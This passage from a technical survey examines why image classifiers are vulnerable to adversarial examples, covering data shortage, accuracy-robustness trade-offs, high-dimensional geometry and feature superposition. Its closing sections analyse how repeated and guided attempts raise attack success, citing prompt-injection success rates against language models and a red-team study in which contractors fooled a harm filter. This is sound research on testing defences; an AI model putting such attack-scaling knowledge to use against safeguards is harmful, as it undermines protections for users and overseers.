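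If the usual limits on changes to photographs preserve the correct label, as researchers intend, the strip example doesn't apply to the standard benchmarks. The model of Tsipras and colleagues could still apply, because a faint pattern can predict the label very reliably on ordinary photographs without affecting what people see.

### Distances between classes in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in standard image datasets. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. If this distance is more than $2\varepsilon$, the attacker cannot make the two images identical.

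| Dataset | Attacker's limit $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN.

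When classes are separated in this way, as in the work of Li and colleagues on network size, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by giving each input the label of the nearest class. Yang and colleagues proved this for the case where any two possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. An image changed by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so its label stays the same.

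The proof relies on the distance between entire classes, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that closer pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. They also point out that the classes in the distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because the Gaussian noise is unbounded and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class.

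But a finite sample from that distribution would pass the same test. Two examples from different classes differ by random amounts in 10,000 weak features, and the largest of these differences determines their $\ell_\infty$ distance. Among 50,000 examples, the smallest distance between classes would typically be above 4, while $2\varepsilon$ is only 0.12. Yet no classifier for this distribution is both highly accurate and highly robust. The measurements therefore cannot rule out a similar conflict in photographs.

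Separation also helps little in finding the robust classifier. A new image can be far from every training image of other classes and just as far from every training image of its own class. Prach and Lampert likewise attribute the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalize, rather than to whether such classifiers exist.

Human vision provides a more direct argument that a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) reason in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that people are such classifiers if they cannot see the perturbations. However, Tsipras and colleagues say that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a network that became as robust as a person might also lose its advantage in standard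 accuracy.

### How far a robust boundary has to move

Nakkiran suggested that accuracy and robustness may conflict because training is restricted to classifiers that are too simple. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) removes this restriction. For two classes, it compares the classifier with the lowest standard error to the one with the lowest robust error, assuming the data distribution is fully known.

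Geometric accuracy depends on how far apart the regions that the ordinary and robust classifiers assign to the same class can be. This distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the ordinary classifier's decision boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the boundary has corners. The best earlier bound was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. That bound is useless in high dimensions, since $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ is about 0.999 for a CIFAR-10 image and $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

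Robustness therefore doesn't require a completely different boundary when attacks are weak. The effect on standard accuracy depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries, since only those inputs get a different label. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, a shift of this size could affect nearly every input, because the attacker's limit is twice the average strength of each weak feature. The theorem also doesn't cover their distribution, because it assumes continuous features and their strong feature takes only two values.

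A version of the theorem for finite training sets requires the number of examples to grow at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{3d/2}$. For inputs with CIFAR-10's dimension and a perturbation limit of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that number has more than 6,900 digits, ignoring constants. The theorem shows that robustness need not reduce accuracy much when classifiers are flexible and data are practically unlimited, but it doesn't establish this for real training sets.

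### A conflict that comes from limited data

Adversarial training adds altered examples with correct labels, and adding correct data can make a learner less accurate. Raghunathan and colleagues showed this in linear regression, in a setting where the true function has no standard or robust error. Their learner starts with too few examples to determine the weights, and it chooses the smallest weights that fit.

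In a simplified version of their example, the output depends on two features with true weights of 1 and 0, and the original training data contain no information about either. The learner sets both weights to 0, so the first is off by 1 and the second is right. Adding a training example in which both features are 1, and the correct output is therefore 1, forces the two weights to add up to 1. The learner chooses the smallest weights that do, 0.5 and 0.5, which moves the first weight closer to its true value and the second farther from it.

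Whether this helps depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary data. If the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, the average squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 + 9 \times 0.25 = 2.5$. The error rises because the learner favors small weights and so divides the effect equally between the features. Enough varied examples would determine both weights and eliminate the error.

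Robust self-training uses unlabelled inputs to keep the robust model's predictions close to those of an ordinary model. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in this setting it also avoids increasing standard error, while reaching the best possible robust error. On CIFAR-10, it improved both standard and robust accuracy over adversarial training at every training-set size they tried. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), found that unlabelled data mostly eliminated the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

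For deep networks, additional data has so far reduced but not eliminated the loss of standard accuracy from robust training. Carmon and colleagues trained a robust network and an ordinary one with the same 500,000 unlabelled images, and the robust network's standard accuracy was 6.7 points lower. The evidence is mixed on whether the loss shrinks as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank with more labelled data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve standard accuracy on small training sets, mainly on MNIST, but reduced it on larger ones. Neither experiment shows how large the loss would be with unlimited data.

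Yang and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the loss of accuracy appears on new images and not on the training set. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images but only 83.5% of unaltered test images, while an ordinary network correctly classified 93.8% of the test images. This fits the finite-data explanation but doesn't prove it, since a network that memorized its training examples could do well on them even if accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflicted in the data.

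Yang and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised the standard accuracy of one version of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. These simultaneous gains show that at least part of the original loss of standard accuracy came from the training method. More than half of that loss remained, since an ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES but not that of PGD training.

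Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, traced some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training to CIFAR-10 training images that a network classified correctly but misclassified after an attack changed them by only 0.8/255. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable attack strength improved its standard accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust. Standard adversarial training applies the same attack limit to every image, so it loses some accuracy without gaining robustness.

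### The accuracy cost of 186 robust models

Bunzel measured the loss of standard accuracy for all 186 models on the *RobustBench* leaderboards he studied. The following table gives the average loss, in percentage points, relative to three kinds of ordinary model.

| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Same or similar design | Exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
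| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model exaggerates how much accuracy robust training loses, because the best ordinary model may also have a better design, more weights, or a huge collection of additional training images. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model has 91.0% standard accuracy, while the typical ordinary counterpart of a robust model has 83.1%. Comparing models of the same design removes much of this difference, so the remaining gap between robust and ordinary models is closer to the effect of robust training.

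Published accuracies for exactly the same design were available for only 90 of the 186 models. For another 94, Bunzel used a related design, which can introduce errors. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.1% standard accuracy, and its listed loss of 20.2 points implies that an ordinary model of similar design would reach 95.3%. Bunzel uses that same figure for the substitute design on CIFAR-10, but a comparable network reaches only 80.8% on CIFAR-100. The 17.5-point average for CIFAR-100 therefore appears too high. The 14.0 points for exact matches are more credible, although they are based on only 10 models.

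Even an exact match doesn't completely isolate the effect of robustness. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models under the $\ell_\infty$ limit used additional training data. If their ordinary counterparts did not, the comparison understates the loss in standard accuracy. In a few cases the robust model had higher standard accuracy than its counterpart, by at most 0.4 points.

The larger drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 could be due to a shortage of data, since the dataset has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class. Another possible reason is that its classes are more alike, so telling them apart may depend more on faint details that an attacker can change.

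On CIFAR-10, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison is far more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, and its standard accuracy is 6.3 points higher. The images and the attacker's limit are the same for both, so some of the earlier network's loss in standard accuracy was avoidable.

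## The view that the cause lies in high-dimensional geometry

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, where distances behave differently than in three dimensions. In 2018, three teams proved that in some high-dimensional spaces, any set of errors that is not extremely small lies close to almost every point. In such a space, even a classifier with a low standard error would have adversarial examples, regardless of how it was designed or trained. More recent geometric explanations concern the network rather than the images.

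### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two classes of points in 500 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. Then they ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from random points on the inner sphere, keeping it on that sphere so that the true label could not change. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

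If a classifier gets a share $e$ of the inner sphere wrong in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-e)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is $2.33/22.4$, or about 0.10. The reason is that each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.045. Whichever point we choose as the north pole, nearly the whole surface is close to the equator. Errors are farthest from other points when they form a cap around a pole, but a cap with 1% of the surface reaches down to 0.10 above the equator. To double the distance, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

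This limit applies to new points but not to a finite training set, which has zero area. A classifier's errors could lie well away from every training point and still be within about 0.10 of a typical new point. High-dimensional geometry therefore allows a very large robust generalization gap, but this doesn't show that training will produce one.

Adversarial examples are avoidable even in this problem, because a classifier with no errors has none. A simpler network designed for spheres learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data. With one million training points, it made no errors in 20 million random tests but still had adversarial examples. Its boundary was an ellipsoid with the wrong width along most of its 500 axes. These errors in width cancel out for a random point, but an attacker can move a point along the axis with the worst error. In this problem, the shortage of data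 causes a tiny error rate, and the geometry places the few misclassified points close enough to correctly classified ones for an attacker to reach them.

### Errors in a cube

Pixel values between 0 and 1 make the space of images a cube. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit for the cube that applies even to a classifier with no standard error. Let $U$ be a class's highest probability density, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. For any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half the cube, a random example is misclassified, or lies within a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a point with a different label, with a probability of at least

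$$1 - U\,\Phi\big(-\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\big).$$

If two classes each fill half the cube evenly, $U$ is 2. The probability is then at least 79% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the usual $\ell_2$ limit for CIFAR-10, and at least 98.8% at $\varepsilon = 1$. These distances are short, since two random points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions are typically 22.6 apart. But when two classes fill the whole cube, a change that crosses the true boundary also changes the true label, as in the example of alternating strips.

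The result is much weaker for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the same formula guarantees vulnerability for only about 6% of examples. A better proof could not raise this figure much, because the bound is nearly exact for some sets of errors.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended these results to every "concentrated" space, where most points are close to any set that contains at least half of the probability. If errors make up 1% of such a space, at least half of all points are close to an error. Most of the remaining points are close to that half, so they are not far from an error either. For example, if images consist of 3,072 independent random numbers, with the same 1% of errors, a bound that Shafahi and colleagues use shows that changing about 170 of those numbers is enough to turn 99% of images into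 errors.

### Whether images are spread out in this way

Real images are not independent random numbers, and the bound for the cube is extremely sensitive to this. Suppose the images of one class were spread evenly but each number used only 90% of its range. Then $U$ would be $(1/0.9)^{3072}$, or about $10^{140}$, and the bound would guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 10, 20 times the usual limit.

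*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) gives a simple case where the bound is vacuous. Each class fills a small box and the two boxes are far apart, so a robust classifier obviously exists. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, argue that whether a robust classifier exists depends on whether the data occupy a small part of the space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that the regions of different classes must also be well separated.

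Measurements suggest that concentration explains only part of the vulnerability. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of images and was, on average, 6.59 away from a random image. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. The shape of the data would therefore allow errors to be about five times farther away. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit that concentration places on robustness for several image benchmarks, and found it far above what the best adversarially trained networks had achieved. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) describes a more accurate method, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that it strengthened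 this conclusion.

High dimensionality alone does not make robustness harder. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions and doubles the Euclidean length of every image. They proved that the smallest change that can defeat every classifier also doubles, so it stays the same size relative to the image's length. Ordinary networks did become more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, so this added vulnerability must come from their training.

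MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 dimensions, slightly more than CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were still far more vulnerable to adversarial examples than those trained on the enlarged MNIST, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues think this is partly because CIFAR-10 images are more varied and therefore fill more of the space. The evidence is only a correlation across two datasets, which also differ in how hard they are to learn.

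### Three features in two dimensions

A layer inside a network can represent a feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' values. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and activating one feature also changes the readings of others. This interference is usually harmless when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together.

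Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example with three classes and two dimensions. The input contains an amount of evidence for each class, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network stores the evidence along three directions:

$$v_1 = (1,0), \qquad v_2 = (0,1), \qquad v_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1).$$

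It adds up $a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3$, then scores each class by how far the total points in that class's direction. The third direction overlaps with the other two, so the scores of the first two classes are

$$a_1 + 0.71\,a_3 \quad\text{and}\quad a_2 - 0.71\,a_3 .$$

Suppose the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 is 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The scores are 0.4, 0.6 and −0.14, and the network correctly chooses class 2. An attacker then raises the evidence for class 3 to 0.2. Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the scores become 0.54, 0.46 and 0.06, and the network chooses class 1. If the three directions were at right angles, the change would have affected only the third score.

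Some arrangements avoid this weakness. If $v_3$ pointed midway between $v_1$ and $v_2$, raising $a_3$ would add the same amount to both their scores. If all three directions were 120 degrees apart, the network would always rank the classes correctly. The weakness therefore depends on how the features overlap as well as how many there are.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the share of features that are zero in a typical input. Sparser features interfere less often, so a network stores more of them.

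Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped when networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by training networks adversarially at a fixed sparsity. This made the networks store fewer features per dimension, and the average interference between features was about half that in ordinary networks.

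Their first experiment is good evidence of a cause in these small networks, although changing the sparsity also changes the inputs. The second shows only that adversarial training reduces superposition, and this reduction could be a side effect of robustness.

The evidence from a real image classifier is weaker. Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, or how to measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's values from a few features. Reconstruction was more accurate for ImageNet networks with stronger adversarial training, which suggests less superposition. They know of no other change that would have this effect. Even if their reading is correct, evidence that robust training reduces superposition does not show that superposition makes ResNet18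 vulnerable.

They also found that PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images in the last stage of ResNet18. An attack that exploits interference would have this effect, but so might an attack that works in some other way.

Stevinson and colleagues removed superposition in an artificial task like the one with three classes by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. The network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without changing the true class. In networks with two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. More classes also make the task harder, but networks with five dimensions showed the same trend. The changes PGD made to inputs were nearly parallel to those calculated from the overlaps between features.

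The arrangement of features also affected whether attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Networks trained on similar data can therefore share weaknesses, because the data lead them to pack features in similar ways.

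These experiments show that superposition can cause vulnerability, but its role in image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. The correlation between the overlaps of class directions and an attack's side effects on other classes fell from 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes to 0.16 when it had ten.

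However, the networks were about equally vulnerable in both cases. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten raised standard accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Superposition in that layer shaped the attacks, but reducing it did not make the network robust. Interference in earlier layers, or something else, could still be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

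### Why adversarial training drops features

In August 2026, Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposed an explanation that connects superposition with non-robust features. He used the same kind of network as Gorton and Lewis but decided in advance which features would be robust. He multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that a small change could easily overwrite the weak ones.

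Elimadi tested four levels of sparsity. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest. In Elimadi's account, a feature that an attacker can overwrite adds to the training loss, so the network does better without it. The network then has fewer features to store and less need for superposition.

The experiment's design made this outcome hard to avoid. The attacker could change an input by about 1 in Euclidean distance, five times the largest value a weak feature could take. Elimadi also chose a range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training. The result demonstrates a possible mechanism but doesn't show that image classifiers work this way.

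If they do, the ResNet18 result has a different explanation. Robust networks would have less superposition because they had discarded brittle features, and the lower superposition might not be what made them robust.

### The dimension of what a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with random noise and adjust the pixels to raise the class's probability past 0.9.

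They measure the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions along which the samples vary substantially. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal component, it is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

One measure of dimension gives 3 for three equal variances and about 2.02 for variances of 1, 1 and 0.01. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first in 2 dimensions, but only 3.5% farther in 20. This measure underestimates high dimensions when samples are limited.

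| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

An ordinary network's set therefore extends in nearly all 3,072 directions. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a set fills so much of the space that every image, including images of other classes, is close to it. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's set had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

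To show how dimension could affect distance, they model the set as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point in a cube of $D$ dimensions. The average squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two random points differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each direction, and moving within the ellipsoid cannot reduce that difference. The second term is the distance left to cover in the other directions if the ellipsoid doesn't extend far enough.

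In simulations with $D = 3072$ and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. In this model, distance depends on the set's size as well as its dimension. If $R$ is close to zero, the formula gives $D/6$ for every $d$, so a small set is far away whatever its dimension. Even a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, well above the 1.74 that an attacker at 8/255 can cover, so the model doesn't account for changes as small as real adversarial ones.

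Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, which were farther from both random noise and natural images. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer for classes with participation ratios of 80 to 140. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its samples looked like noise.

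This is a correlation, and the sampling method may produce part of it. A tiny change to random noise is enough to make an ordinary network classify it as a cat, so the samples remain almost pure noise, which varies equally in every direction. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the ordinary network's figure. A robust network requires larger changes, so less of the noise remains. The measured dimension may therefore be high because the network is easy to fool, rather than the other way round.

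The comparison with people also has a weakness, because people would accept many images that are not in a set of photographs. A photograph of a cat still looks like a cat with faint noise added in any of the 3,072 directions. A perfectly robust classifier would have to accept these noisy images too, so the set of images it accepts as cats would strictly also have full dimension, though it would be very thin in most directions.

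None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension of these sets. Adversarial training could make a network robust in some other way and lower the dimension as a by-product. A more direct test would reduce the dimension without adversarial training and check whether robust accuracy rises.

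## What each explanation predicts about future attacks

After a developer has trained a network to resist an attack, the network can still fail in three ways:

- The known attack succeeds on a new input.
- A stronger search finds a harmful change that was within the permitted limits all along but that the training attack missed.
- An attacker makes an alteration outside the perturbation set used in training.

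If a CIFAR-10 network is trained against seven-step PGD at 8/255, the same attack may still succeed on a photograph that wasn't in the training data. If it fails, a more thorough search such as AutoAttack may still succeed within 8/255. Rotating the photograph slightly moves its edges and so changes some pixels by far more than 8/255, which puts the rotated picture outside the perturbation set. Robust error counts only failures on new inputs under the strongest possible search within that set, so a network with no robust error could still misclassify every rotated picture.

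### Predictions of the six explanations

| Explanation | Known attack on new inputs | Stronger search within the same set | Alterations outside the set | Transfer to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Failures shrink with more data | Failures shrink with more data | No prediction | Yes, if the models share training data |
| Network too small | Failures persist until networks are much larger | Same | Larger networks can resist other small changes; otherwise no prediction | No prediction |
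| Overfitting | Better training removes failures | Succeeds if the network has overfitted to a weak attack | No prediction | Weak |
| Brittle features | Failures persist while the network uses these features | Succeeds if the training attack missed a brittle feature | Failures return if the set left out a brittle feature | Strong, even without shared training data |
| Accuracy–robustness conflict | Failures persist while developers insist on top accuracy | Same | No prediction | Strong in the simplest model |
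| Geometry | Failures persist until the representation changes | Same | A better representation can resist other small changes; otherwise no prediction | Depends on the version |

If the cause is a shortage of examples, a larger training set should make failures rarer whichever attack is used to find them. The theorems behind this explanation assume a fixed set of perturbations, so they don't cover perturbations outside it. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their lower bound still holds if nobody alters individual inputs but the centre of each class moves by up to $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, in the worst direction. A shortage of data could therefore also cause failures when conditions change after training.

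That lower bound relies on a single change per class that defeats every classifier trained on the same examples. But the change exploits chance features of those examples, so it may not work against a classifier trained on different ones. Suppose that, in the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian example, two classifiers each learn from a different single data point. The best attack on one lowers its average score by 20,300 but lowers the other's by only about 800, and the second classifier still gets more than 99.9% of the attacked inputs right.

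If networks fail because they are too small, they should keep failing until they are much larger. Under the law of robustness, larger networks can fit their data more smoothly. A smoother network would also resist changes that were absent from its training, as long as those changes were small in Euclidean distance. A rotated picture can be far from the original in Euclidean distance, so smoothness guarantees little against rotation.

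If overfitting is the cause, failures should be specific to a training run, and an adversarial example for one network should often fail against another. Studies by Dong and colleagues and by Lee and Chung complicate this prediction, because separately trained networks did poorly on the same training images. Many networks might be vulnerable on the same inputs, but each to a different change. A network can also overfit to the attack used in training, as in Mądry and colleagues' experiments with one-step attacks, and a stronger attack will then succeed.

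Whether a feature is brittle depends on which perturbations are allowed. For example, pixel changes of up to 8/255 may be too faint to erase a strong texture, so a network adversarially trained on such changes can safely rely on that texture. A slight blur might still erase it and cause an error. Failures therefore return whenever the training perturbations leave out a change that disrupts a feature the network relies on. These failures should transfer even between models that share no training examples.

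If accuracy and robustness conflict, neither more data nor a larger network will help a developer who insists on the highest standard accuracy. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, one fixed change per class defeats every classifier with very high standard accuracy. A developer can avoid these failures by accepting somewhat lower accuracy.

The geometric explanations make different predictions about whether attacks transfer between networks. If almost every point is close to an error, failures persist unless the error rate is practically zero. But different networks may make different errors, so there is no reason to expect an attack on one to work on another. Superposition predicts that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features in similar ways.

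Salvatore and colleagues predict that failures will persist until the set of images a network assigns to a given class has far fewer dimensions. Training on more data, or for a different goal, may not be enough. In CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images to match pictures with text, the set of images that closely matched "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000, out of a possible 150,528. The ratio for a string of random letters was about as high. The sampling again started from random noise, which may have inflated both figures.

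### Why a small error rate does not stop an attacker

Suppose that each attempt to fool a model succeeds with probability $p$, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 1,000 attempts have a 9.5% chance of at least one success. With 10,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is 99.995%. To keep the attacker's chance at 1% over 100,000 attempts, the developer would have to reduce the success rate to about one in 10 million.

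The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next one's chance of success, and that every attempt has the same chance. An image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same picture, so after a failed attack the attacker has to vary the picture or the change made to it. A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so a request that failed once can succeed on a later attempt.

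Some targets may also be much easier than others. Imagine 100 targets, of which 99 are completely secure and one gives way in 1% of attempts. The average success rate is still one in 10,000. An attacker who needs one particular target, chosen at random, has at most a 1% chance of success, however many attempts they make. But an attacker who is satisfied with any target can spread 100,000 attempts evenly over all of them. The weak target then receives 1,000 attempts, and the chance of success is again above 99.99%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula for independent attempts with different success rates $p_i$:

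$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i).$$

They found that much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to cause a failure. A test with a thousand requests can miss these, while a deployed model may receive billions a day.

Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, show how much this variation matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates against GPT 5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for fifteen, compared with the 38% expected if the fifteen attempts were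 independent.

A mixture of easy and hard targets would produce this pattern. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that for a single target, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many targets can shrink much more slowly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how success rates vary across targets with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The share of targets that survive $N$ attempts is then roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means that many targets are very hard to break. The Decoder's figures for ten and 100 attempts correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.25. If the trend continued, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would succeed about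 79% of the time.

A single-attempt success rate can therefore be misleading even for comparing attacks. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that succeeded less often on the first attempt succeeded more often within 15 attempts.

A test in which every attack fails gives limited reassurance. After 6,000 prompt injections failed in a trial, the programmer Willison (2026) warned that a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. Even for attempts of the same kind, 6,000 independent failures show only that the success rate is below about one in 2,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, another 10,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that prompts that have not yet made a model fail can still differ in how likely they are to do so.

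### How guided search changes the calculation

An attacker who learns from each attempt can succeed much sooner than these formulas suggest. Suppose an attack requires getting all 13 yes-or-no choices right. A random guess succeeds once in 8,192 attempts on average. If the model's score shows whether each change helps, the attacker can settle the choices one at a time, which takes about 14 attempts.

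For images, the difference can be far greater. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the attacker can use the gradient to find the most harmful change in a single step. If the attacker instead chose at random whether to raise or lower each input by the full $\varepsilon$, the chance of shifting the score by half as much would be less than $10^{-166}$. A classifier can therefore pass any feasible number of random tests and still fail against the first guided attack.

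People can guide a search too. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* trained a filter to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Among about 100,000 ordinary story snippets, the filter missed only 2 of the 2,447 that contained an injury. Yet contractors who wrote their own snippets found one that fooled it in an average of 44 minutes, or 26 minutes with a tool that highlighted important words and suggested replacements. The comparison isn't exact, because the filter's cut-off was much stricter in the test on ordinary snippets than in the contractors' tool.

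### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Several explanations can be true of the same network. For instance, brittle features can create a need for more data, and a small dataset can make overfitting worse. Removing one cause may therefore reduce failures without eliminating them, so partial success doesn't show that it was the main cause.

A useful experiment would train the same network on larger and larger datasets, using early stopping in every run. Without early stopping, robust accuracy might improve only because the extra data reduced overfitting. If robust error kept falling towards zero, a shortage of examples would be the best explanation. If it levelled off, researchers could try a larger network next. If that didn't help either, a conflict between robustness and accuracy or a problem with the network's representation would become more likely.

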